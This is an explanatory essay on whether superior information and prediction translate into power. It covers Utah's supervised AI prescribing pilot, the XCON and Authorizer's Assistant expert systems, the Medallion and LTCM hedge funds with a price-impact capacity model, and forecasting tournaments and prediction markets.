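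Utah has given an AI system more authority. The state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews each prescription after the AI issues it. After those 500 patients, the physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

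After the hundredth patient, the AI makes each decision, and a physician can only correct it afterward. The state keeps control over the arrangement as a whole. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company limited relief from regulation for 12 months without endorsing its technology. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws that the agreement doesn't waive.

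Nolla's AI did not need to outperform the best dermatologists to get this authority. Acne is common and the permitted treatments are fairly low-risk, so Utah risked little by letting a machine decide. MAI-DxO has a far more impressive record on much harder cases, but a mistaken diagnosis in those cases could kill someone, and no hospital has yet let it decide alone.

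## XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Unlike MYCIN, which never reached the wards, the expert system XCON went into regular use in a computer factory in January 1980. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, used it to work out how to assemble the machines its customers ordered. Within a few years XCON was configuring nearly all of Digital's computers, and for some time it was the only commercial example by which other companies could judge expert systems. XCON continued to configure computers well while Digital fell behind in the computer business.

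### From an order to a working computer

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components from a list of 420, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Some orders combined parts that wouldn't work together, and about one in five lacked something essential. Employees called technical editors had to find these problems and draw diagrams for the technicians who built the machine. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, describes this step as a bottleneck that the company had often tried and failed to automate.

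In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to build a prototype. He called the program R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON. McDermott (1980) estimates in *R1* that anyone configuring a VAX needed more than 3,300 facts about the components, such as their voltages, as well as the rules for combining them. Many of those rules were unwritten, so he had to get them from Digital's experts.

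Here are three of the rules in plain words:

- A master tape drive can control up to seven slave drives. If an order has more than seven slaves for each master, add the part that turns a slave into a master.
- A massbus, a fast connection for storage devices, can serve up to eight disk drives and master tape drives. If the order has too many for its massbuses, add another massbus adaptor.
- If the machine has more than three adaptors in total, add an expansion cabinet.

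Suppose a customer orders 15 ordinary disk drives, one master tape drive and nine slaves, with two massbus adaptors and one adaptor for other devices. The disk drives and the master make 16 devices, which just fit on two massbuses. But one master can't control nine slaves, so the program turns one slave into a second master. There are now 17 devices, which require a third massbus. This adds a fourth adaptor, so the machine also needs another cabinet. A technical editor who at first overlooked the tape drives might have had to redo much of the layout.

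XCON worked forward from the order, unlike MYCIN, which worked backward from a possible conclusion. At each step, XCON looked for rules whose conditions matched the partly finished design and applied one. If two rules matched, it preferred the more specific one. An average order in Digital's 1979 test took just over 1,000 steps, and the program rarely had to undo one.

### XCON's accuracy and savings

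McDermott had agreed to deliver, by the end of September 1979, a program that could configure at least 75% of orders correctly. Digital then tested it on 50 recent orders, and six experts spent an hour or more checking each result. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) reports 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders (76%) were right. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that the human technical editors didn't work out at all. The experts thought XCON would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses. The test didn't measure this, because no technical editors configured the same orders for comparison.

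By June 1980 XCON had configured more than 500 orders, according to McDermott's conference paper, also titled *R1* (1980). But from May to December that year, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups. Three were the system's fault (wrong facts about components, wrong rules and missing rules), and the other two were errors in the order data and staff misunderstanding a correct answer. XCON therefore got roughly 24% of orders wrong, about the same rate as in the test. People at Digital had expected it to get no more than 10% wrong by then.

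XCON improved greatly with use. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a course page, puts its accuracy at 95% to 98% and the number of orders it had processed by 1986 at 80,000.

The savings are less certain. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported in the late 1980s that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year, but gave no source. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) put the net return from XCON and its related programs at more than $40 million a year. Barker and O'Connor both worked at Digital, and Dennis O'Connor had been XCON's main sponsor since 1979, so they were well placed to know the savings but also had a reason to present the program favorably. Neither figure appears to come from an outside audit.

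### The cost of keeping the rules up to date

XCON's rule base grew throughout the 1980s, apart from a rewrite in 1980 that removed redundant rules:

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version ready for Digital's test |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version |
| December 1980 | 850 | Version in use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
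| 1984 | 2,500 | Version for every VAX-11 made in the US and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Version that Digital was preparing to replace |

The growth in the number of rules between April and September 1979 surprised McDermott. His prototype already had the basic knowledge for the job, but handling special cases required adding twice as many rules as it already had. Experts tended to remember a special case only when they saw the program get it wrong.

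Digital also kept changing its products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, found that about half the rules changed every year, which for 6,200 rules is about 60 a week. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but the program was becoming harder to change, and Digital had developed a new programming language for XCON's successor.

Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital set up a group of 12 for XCON, and its programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the language. Even with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, the group needed about a year to take over the work. A conventional program would have needed updates too, but XCON's rules affected one another, so the people changing them had to understand both the products and the program.

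Engineers at AT&T had the same problem with telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's computers. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a system that kept product descriptions in one place and checked them for contradictions. This made updates easier, but engineers still had to supply the new facts and could not control when the products changed.

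### Why Digital absorbed XCON so easily

Digital wanted the problem solved because configuration was causing a lot of people "a large amount of grief," as McDermott puts it. Most doctors, by contrast, were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics before MYCIN. Digital still wouldn't fund the work until it had seen a prototype, so Carnegie Mellon had to take the first risk.

McDermott attributes XCON's success partly to luck. He and a colleague almost started with Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components, and he thinks the program would probably have failed at Digital if they had. The group around XCON was also small at first, and its sponsors took care not to promise too much, so it disappointed few people and made no enemies.

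XCON threatened little that managers cared about. It began in manufacturing and later helped the sales staff, but it had no influence over which computers Digital designed or what they cost. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before technicians used them.

XCON's authority was limited even within manufacturing, as a factory's complaint in July 1980 shows. XCON added the missing parts to every incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and contact the customer, who had the right to decide whether to buy the missing parts and might want the unmatched components as spares. McDermott's team changed the program to also produce a second plan that left out the unmatched components.

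For Digital's management, the outcome was clearly *absorbed*. The technical editors came closer to displacement, since XCON took over much of their work. But the decisions they lost were about cables and cabinets, and managers kept their power over the business.

### Digital's decline and sale to Compaq

In the 1980s, personal computers and workstations became powerful enough to do much of the work of a VAX at a far lower price. Digital was slow to respond. It introduced three lines of personal computers in 1982, but they were incompatible with one another, none was fully compatible with IBM's, and they sold poorly. Digital also kept investing in large machines, including the VAX 9000 mainframe.

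Management remained confident. In internal memos from around the time of the VAX 9000, Digital told its staff that it had "the best people, best products, enough money, and magnificent technology", and reported that it was profitable and investing $1.5 billion that year in new products. In the 1992 fiscal year it lost about $2.8 billion, and its founder, Ken Olsen, resigned. Compaq, a personal computer maker founded in 1982, bought Digital in 1998 for $9.6 billion.

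XCON could not have prevented this. Its rules described how to fit parts into a VAX, and it had no data on competitors' prices or on what customers would want in five years. Even the higher estimate of its savings was about one seventieth of Digital's 1992 loss. Cheaper computers also had fewer options, so they needed less configuring. XCON may even have made it easier for Digital to keep selling complicated machines, although there is no sign that managers kept the VAX for that reason.

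XCON is good evidence that a company can have an excellent system for one task and still fail because of decisions the system has no part in. XCON gave managers no advice about strategy, so the case is not evidence that managers ignore better strategic advice. A fairer test of that would have been a program that predicted demand for the VAX better than Digital's managers could.

### American Express's Authorizer's Assistant

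American Express had an expert system, the Authorizer's Assistant, that lasted much longer. The company's authorization computers approved most charges by themselves but referred unusual ones to human authorizers. *Time*'s example is a $5,000 Oriental rug. The Authorizer's Assistant went into production in late 1988 and began handling these referrals. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) explains that the system decided some of them automatically and sent the rest to an authorizer with its advice.

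Dr. Dobb's reported that the system did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. The magazine also reported that American Express had abandoned an earlier expert system because the project was too broad and poorly defined.

The Authorizer's Assistant was still running in 2001. Marilyn Stark, the director in charge of it, said it had more than 3,000 core rules and that the company had never had to rewrite the original rule base (Hernandez, *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, 2001). The president of the firm that supplied the software said only five people maintained it, though he had an interest in making upkeep sound cheap. According to lemonodor's *Authorization Assistance* (2003), a member of the project wrote in April 2003 that his team had to reassess the whole application and that he expected pressure to rewrite it in another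 programming language.

The rules in American Express's system probably aged more slowly than XCON's. A rule about a particular disk drive is useless once nobody sells the drive. Credit policies also change, but a history of unpaid bills remains a warning sign for decades. American Express also stayed in business, which kept the system useful.

The Authorizer's Assistant at American Express had more authority than XCON, since it could approve a purchase before any employee saw it. Management still decided how much authority such systems had. A companion program, the Credit Assistant, reviewed risky accounts. Through a control panel, managers could let it settle more cases without human intervention when there were too many for the staff. American Express had *absorbed* the method, even though the programs made decisions that employees used to make.

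### The end of the expert-system boom

XCON's success helped start a boom in expert systems. According to Time, in the late 1980s IBM had 50 in use and expected the number to double every year for several years, while the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. New firms sold software for writing rules, and others sold expensive computers designed for AI programs.

Some researchers expected trouble well before the peak. At a 1984 conference panel published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among experienced colleagues, who worried that inflated expectations would end in disaster. XCON's author, John McDermott, was on the same panel.

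The market for special AI computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs. The change should have helped expert systems, because companies no longer had to buy special equipment to run them. American Express eventually moved the Authorizer's Assistant to an ordinary IBM computer. The fall in hardware sales is therefore poor evidence that expert systems didn't work.

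The programs had limits, though. Software Memories' *AI memories* blames the industry's failure partly on how hard the rules were to maintain and on the systems' inability to learn from data. It also criticizes the assumption that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. XCON's history supports this criticism, since Digital's experts once swore that McDermott had all the relevant knowledge for two parts of the task, and they were wrong.

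In *Tiger in a Cage*, Edward Feigenbaum (1993), a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, said the technology had brought great savings and made professional work ten to several hundred times faster. Yet he said that industry had been "cautious, slow" to adopt it, and he could not explain why. Upkeep was probably a large part of the reason, since a company could buy the software once but had to keep paying people who understood both the rules and the business.

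Many of the surviving systems became ordinary parts of company software. Wright and colleagues report that AT&T used to need one to two weeks to get the specifications for one kind of telephone equipment to the factory, but with its configurator it could send a valid order at the push of a button.

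## Quantitative hedge funds: Medallion and Long-Term Capital Management

XCON could save Digital money only because managers wanted it and allowed its use in the factory. An investor needs much less cooperation to act on better predictions, so finance is a good test of whether dependence on other people held the earlier challengers back.

Quantitative hedge funds are private investment funds that use mathematical models to make most of their trades. The most successful is Medallion, which began in 1988 at Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, is the most famous failure.

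### Medallion's record

The finance professor Bradford Cornell analyzed Medallion's returns from 1988 to 2018 in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019). LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* summarizes his figures. The fund returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after them. Because returns varied, the compound rate before fees was slightly lower than the average, at 63.3%. At that rate, $100 would have grown to $398.7 million. Someone who knew in advance each month whether US shares would beat Treasury bills would have turned the same $100 into $331,288.

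Medallion had no losing year before fees, but it started badly, as Teitelbaum recounts in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*. By April 1989 the fund had fallen about 30% from its peak, and Simons insisted on stopping to find out why. His colleagues spent six months overhauling the trading system, and in 1990 the fund gained 55.9% after fees.

Luck is a poor explanation for Medallion's record. Among thousands of hedge funds, a few will have long winning streaks by luck, but Medallion's worst annual return before fees from 1990 to 2018 was 31.5%. The fund also tended to do better when the stock market fell, so its returns weren't simply a reward for taking the risks that shareholders take. Cornell's figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), not from published accounts, but the fortunes of Renaissance's owners make them believable.

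Medallion's advantage on each trade was tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right 50.75% of the time (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). If each trade wins or loses $1, the average gain is 1.5 cents. After 1,000 independent trades, the expected profit is $15, but luck typically moves the result by about $32 either way, so the trader loses money about a third of the time. After a million trades, the expected profit is $15,000 and the typical swing is $1,000, so an overall loss is almost impossible. A casino makes money in roughly the same way, although real trades aren't fully independent. Zuckerman adds that Medallion could borrow large sums cheaply, which multiplied its small gains.

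### Why the fund could not keep compounding

If Medallion had started with $10 billion and grown by 63.3% a year, it would have had about $1.35 trillion after ten years and $180 trillion after twenty, which is more than the world's annual output. It would have run out of assets to buy long before then.

Renaissance instead kept the fund small. It stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993 and later removed them altogether. Oster and Burton (2024), in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*, date the removal to 2005, while other accounts give 2006. A report from the time in Institutional Investor accounts for both dates. Renaissance arranged the buyout in 2005, and from 2006 the only investors were employees, former employees and their families. Renaissance's chief financial officer said the purpose was to limit the fund's size and protect its returns.

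Medallion had $5.4 billion at the time of the buyout and stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, even though it earned more than 29% after fees every year, because it paid out the profits. Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, also describes the payouts but puts the fund's size at only $3.5 billion, which doesn't fit the yearly figures. He adds that the owners had to put the money they received into worse investments.

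### Deriving the capacity limit

A large buyer pushes up the price of what it buys, so it pays more than the price that made the purchase attractive. Traders call this *price impact*. A strategy's *capacity limit* is the amount invested beyond which adding more money lowers its total profit.

A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Let S be the size of the fund and a the return it would earn if it were too small to affect prices. Suppose the cost of price impact, as a share of the fund, grows with the square root of its size. The return is then

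a − b√S

where b measures how costly impact is for this strategy. Total profit is the return multiplied by the size of the fund:

P = aS − bS^(3/2)

Profit stops rising when one more dollar adds nothing to it, which happens when

a − (3/2)b√S = 0

so that √S = 2a/3b and S = (2a/3b)². At that size the return is a − b(2a/3b) = a/3. A fund that maximizes its profit therefore gives up two thirds of its original return to price impact.

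Here is an invented fund with a = 90% and b chosen so that profit peaks at $10 billion:

| Size of fund | Return | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.5 billion | 60% | $1.5 billion |
| $5 billion | 48% | $2.4 billion |
| $10 billion | 30% | $3.0 billion |
| $15 billion | 17% | $2.5 billion |
| $22.5 billion | 0% | nothing |

Owners with other uses for their money should stop adding to the fund before the peak, because the last dollars earn almost nothing. If they could earn 10% elsewhere, the best size for this fund would be about $7.9 billion.

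The model probably doesn't describe Medallion exactly. If $10 billion had been the size with the highest profit, and the fund earned 66% at that size, the same strategy should have earned 198% when the fund was tiny. Medallion earned far less than that in the early 1990s. Either Renaissance kept the fund well below the size with the highest profit or its predictions improved as the fund grew, and both are likely.

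### Evidence for the square root

The square root comes from measurements of how prices respond to large orders. Traders usually split such an order into many small ones. According to the square-root law, the whole order moves the price by roughly the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, buying 1% of a day's volume pushes its price up by about 0.2%, and buying 4% pushes it up by about 0.4%.

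The best evidence is from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify the trading accounts. They estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size, where 0.5 means that impact grows with the square root of order size and 1 means that it grows in proportion. The average across 2,299 measurements of individual stocks was 0.489. Their method also gave 0.489 for a simulated market that followed the square-root law exactly, so the small gap from 0.5 probably comes from a flaw in the method.

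Studies of other markets have found similar results. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, found a power of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures orders placed by Capital Fund Management, a French hedge fund. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root fitted trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line. However, *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites a higher estimate of about 0.7 for London.

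Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) traces it to the mechanics of how markets absorb small orders. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) call the law one of the most robust regularities in the study of markets, but criticize a recent attempt to derive it from the unpredictability of prices. That explanation seems to require that participants in an anonymous market can tell which trades belong to the same investor, which they doubt.

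A strategy's capacity is limited whatever the exact power relating price impact to trade size. Hey and colleagues calculate that a trader facing square-root impact should lose two thirds of a predicted gain to impact, as in the model above. If impact were proportional to trade size, the share would be half. The physicist Doyne Farmer assumed proportional impact in *Market force, ecology and evolution* and still found that profit rises with size to a maximum and then falls. He called the most profitable size a strategy's "carrying capacity".

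The step from single orders to a whole fund is more uncertain, because the model assumes that a growing fund makes the same trades in larger amounts. Finding new patterns in new markets would raise the limit, but Medallion's researchers evidently didn't find enough to justify keeping the profits in the fund.

### Renaissance's ordinary funds

Renaissance had good reason to build a fund larger than Medallion, and in August 2005 it tried to do so by opening the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) to outside investors. Simons said RIEF could theoretically manage $100 billion. Medallion turned over its holdings dozens of times a year, while RIEF kept its positions for months or longer.

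Slower trading raises capacity, as *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) also finds, because the fund pays for price impact less often. If a slower fund in the model above had one twentieth of the impact cost but beat the market by only 10% when small, its profit would peak at a fund size of about $49 billion. That is nearly five times the size of the faster fund, but at that size the slower fund would beat the market by only 3.3%.

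RIEF aimed to beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by 4 to 6 percentage points a year. It had $25.6 billion by September 2007. Its results, and those of a second public fund, Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA), have been far more ordinary than Medallion's:

| Period | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | up 76% | up 8.5% | up 3.2% |
| 2020, to mid-April | up 24% | down 7% | down 9% |
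| October 2025 | not public | down 14.4% | down 15.6% |
| 2026, to the end of October | not public | up 12.3% | up 22.4% |

The 2025 losses came in a month when most systematic funds ended roughly flat, according to InvestmentNews. *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that RIEF recovered 12.65% in November 2025, leaving it up 2.34% for the year. A multistrategy fund at AQR, a rival quantitative firm, gained 19.6% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The public funds did better in 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* gives their gains to the end of October.

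Medallion's results become public only occasionally. Oster and Burton put its average return after fees at almost 40% a year through 2023.

Renaissance ran all these funds, but its skill at predicting prices over short periods evidently didn't carry over to months. Alternatively, the firm may have saved its best ideas for Medallion, the fund its employees own. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor that he had seen no evidence of anything nefarious, and that regulators had spent two years in the firm's offices without finding any. Even if Renaissance did favor Medallion, it would have needed to ration its best ideas only because they couldn't absorb much more money.

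### Imitation and the losses of August 2007

A trading advantage also shrinks when rivals discover it. If a model predicts that a $100 share will soon be worth $101, the first buyer can make up to $1 per share. If other traders have already pushed the price to $100.60, the next buyer can make at most 40 cents.

Renaissance worked hard to prevent this. It gave everyone from managing directors to cleaning staff a share of the profits, and as a result few people left. It also sued two former researchers, alleging that they had taken trade secrets, which they denied. Competitors interviewed for BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* also credited the firm's powerful computers, better data and close attention to how its own trades move prices. In 2020 Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that it was only a matter of time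 before others worked out its algorithms. As far as outsiders can tell, that hadn't happened by 2023.

Rivals can hurt a fund even without discovering its exact methods. In June 2007 Renaissance and AQR shared four of their ten largest stock holdings. When many funds own the same shares, one fund that sells to raise cash can push prices down and cause losses for the others. Those that have borrowed heavily must then sell too, and prices fall further, although nothing has changed at the companies.

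This probably happened in August 2007. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT simulated a simple strategy that bought shares that had just done badly and bet against those that had just done well. It lost almost 7% from August 7 to 9 and gained nearly 6% on August 10. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. They couldn't see anyone's trades, but the quick rebound fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

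Morgan Stanley's quantitative traders lost $390 million in one day in August. The turmoil also affected Medallion, but the fund finished the month up 3.9%. A fund that could wait for the rebound did much better than one whose lenders demanded repayment on the Thursday.

### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM had suffered a much worse version of this in 1998. John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, had started the firm with colleagues and academics, including Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize for work on pricing options. The fund earned around 40% in both 1995 and 1996.

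Many of LTCM's trades were bets that two similar prices would move closer together. For example, a newly issued 30-year US government bond often costs slightly more than one issued six months earlier, because it is easier to sell. LTCM could buy the older bond and bet against the newer one. If interest rates changed, both prices would move about equally and the fund would lose little. It would profit when the newer bond lost its premium.

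The profit on such a trade is a tiny fraction of the money involved, so LTCM borrowed heavily. The main official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of US financial regulators. The fund began 1998 with $4.8 billion of investors' capital and had about $125 billion in assets at the end of August. At those figures, it held $26 of assets for each dollar of capital. A 1% gain on the assets would earn investors 26%, before borrowing costs, and a 3.8% fall would wipe them out.

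In August Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider. By the end of the month its capital was down to $2.3 billion. The loss equaled only 2% of its assets but more than half its capital. LTCM now held $54 of assets for each dollar of capital, so a further 1.8% fall in the value of those assets would wipe out its remaining capital. To return to its earlier ratio of assets to capital, it would have had to sell about $65 billion of assets in a market with few buyers. Other traders had copied its positions and were trying to sell as well.

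Long-Term Capital Management had also made itself more fragile. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to investors, much as Medallion paid out its profits, but it didn't reduce its positions to match. If it had kept that money and lost the same amount, it would have had $5 billion left at the end of August 1998.

LTCM lost most of its remaining capital in September. On September 23, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together but contributed no money. The firms acted largely to protect themselves. According to the Working Group, LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could together lose $3 billion to $5 billion if the fund collapsed. The 14 firms gradually wound up the fund and had their money back by early 2000.

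### Whether LTCM had an information advantage

LTCM's collapse may not have been the defeat of a superior information processor. Its partners were brilliant, but that doesn't show that the fund predicted markets better than others did, and its returns are ambiguous evidence. With about $25 of assets for each dollar of capital, a 40% return requires a gain of only 1.6% on the assets after borrowing costs. That gain could come from better predictions, or it could be payment for risk, like the premiums an insurer collects for covering houses against earthquakes. Such an insurer can look skilled until an earthquake happens, so a few good years aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Medallion's record is much more convincing because it lasted three decades and included the crises of 1998 and 2008.

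The banks' recovery of their money suggests that LTCM was right about many of the prices. The new owners had enough capital to wait and could profit as markets calmed. LTCM misjudged how far prices could move against it first and how many of its seemingly separate bets would fail together. The Working Group also criticized the banks, which had lent on generous terms without knowing the fund's total positions. LTCM's borrowing wasn't unusual by Wall Street standards, since the four largest US investment banks averaged $27 of assets for each dollar of capital at the end of 1998.

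LTCM therefore probably had a modest advantage in pricing and understood its own risks poorly. Its failure is weak evidence that better information fails to bring power, and stronger evidence that a challenger using borrowed money still depends on other people, because lenders can end a trade before it has time to succeed.

### What Renaissance's owners did with the money

Medallion's outcome as a fund was *contained*. It stayed small because larger trades would have destroyed the profits it was looking for. Nobody blocked it, and it didn't need a minister or hospital consultant to carry out its decisions. Despite its limited size, Fin24 (2016) reported that it had made about $55 billion in profit over 28 years, and its owners could use their share to gain influence outside finance.

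Politics was one route. Simons and his wife, Marilyn, gave more than $109 million to Democratic candidates and supporting committees from 2015 until his death in 2024, according to Oster and Burton. Mercer and his daughter Rebekah were major donors to the Republicans, especially to Donald Trump in 2016. The Mercers had also funded Breitbart News, whose head, Steve Bannon, took over Trump's campaign that August. The Mercers had access to the winning side, though nobody can say how much their money changed the result. Zuckerman writes that Simons asked Mercer to step down as co-chief executive because the controversy over his politics was damaging morale, and Mercer left that post at the start of 2018.

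The firm's wealth thus helped both parties, and a good part of its influence may have canceled out. Simons and his wife Marilyn also made political donations equal to only about 0.3% of his estimated $31.8 billion fortune.

He gave far more to science and education, including $500 million to Stony Brook University's endowment in 2023. When the US government cut funding for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, he and other Renaissance employees contributed $13 million in 2005 to keep it running. He also spent more than $25 million on a program for math teachers, and a 2007 law created a federal program based on it. Congress decided the federal program's budget, and Teitelbaum found him angry about how little the government planned to spend on it.

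The owners had less success with the tax authorities. Medallion made most of its money on short-term trades, which the United States taxes more heavily than investments held for over a year. From about 2000, banks held many of the fund's positions in their own accounts, Renaissance's algorithms directed the trading, and Medallion held options on the value of the accounts. By waiting more than a year to exercise an option, Medallion could claim the lower tax rate, even if some trades in the account had lasted only seconds. A Senate subcommittee estimated in 2014 that this had saved Renaissance's investors more than $6 billion in tax.

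In 2021 current and former Renaissance executives agreed to settle with the Internal Revenue Service. The Wall Street Journal reported that they would pay as much as $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, and that Simons would pay a further $670 million. People at the firm had by then given large donations to both major political parties, but the settlement was still one of the largest in the agency's history.

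Medallion is the clearest case so far of an information advantage turning into money, and the money went to the people who owned the algorithms. It is weaker evidence about how much power such an advantage could bring, because Simons never used most of his fortune to seek control over anything. He wanted to support mathematics, autism research and Democratic candidates.

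## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets inside governments and companies

Forecasters inside a government or company depend on someone else to act on their predictions, much as the Pentagon's systems analysts did in the 1960s. The Medallion fund could trade on its predictions without persuading anyone that they were right.

Since about 2000, researchers have tested two ways of getting better forecasts from groups of people. In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities, and the organizers score them once the outcome is known. In a prediction market, people bet on the outcome, and the price gives the probability. Both methods have done well against experts, but few institutions have made them a regular part of their decision-making.

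### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, first used for weather forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, two people forecast the same three events:

| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
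| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A president resigns by June | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Oil passes $100 a barrel | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Two countries sign a treaty | No | 90% | 0.81 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.28 | | 0.22 |

Ana came closer on two of the three events, but her confident mistake about the treaty made her overall score worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time.

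The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Ben believes an event is 70% likely and says so, he can expect a score of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 100%, he can expect 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

When the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that one group of forecasters did 30% better than another, he seems to mean that its Brier score was 30% lower, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A drop from 0.20 to 0.14, for example, would be a 30% improvement. Someone who is always 72% sure, and right 72% of the time, can expect a score of about 0.20. To get 0.14, they would have to be 83% sure and right 83% of the time.

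### How trades become a probability

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If the contract trades at 60 cents, the price implies a roughly 60% chance of a test. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the price is too high sell, which pushes it down.

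A market inside an organization may have too few traders for this to work. Ford and the US intelligence agencies therefore used a program that is always willing to trade, based on a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. If the program has sold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of the next "yes" share is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b controls how far each purchase moves the price. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 0.50. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, the price rises to 0.62. She pays about 28 points in total and will receive 50 if the event happens. If she thinks the chance is 62%, she has no reason to buy more, so the price has ended up at her estimate.

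### The Pentagon's canceled market

The first attempt to use a prediction market in US national security ended before trading began. Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that a National Science Foundation official persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on such markets from 2001. One result was the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let people bet on political and military events, mainly in the Middle East.

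A trial of the market was due to start on August 1, 2003. According to *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the market's website gave examples of possible contracts, including the overthrow of the king of Jordan, the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack.

Wyden and another Democratic senator, Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a news conference on July 28. The next morning John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to drop it, as Mark (2003) reported in *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*. DARPA withdrew the same day, but in its announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (DARPA, 2003), it still maintained that futures markets were good at predicting things such as election results.

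The Pentagon had planned to spend $8 million on the program through 2005, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003). Hanson told Nextgov that the "unfortunate examples" on the website had killed it. A public site was taking bets on whether John Poindexter, the DARPA official in charge, would still have his job at the end of August.

The Policy Analysis Market was blocked before it opened, so nobody knows whether its forecasts would have been accurate. Senators objected to letting people profit from murder and terrorism, an objection that would have applied even if the forecasts were accurate.

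### The IARPA tournament

The intelligence agencies tried again more quietly. IARPA, their counterpart to DARPA, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and whether particular leaders would stay in power. Every day, each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator.

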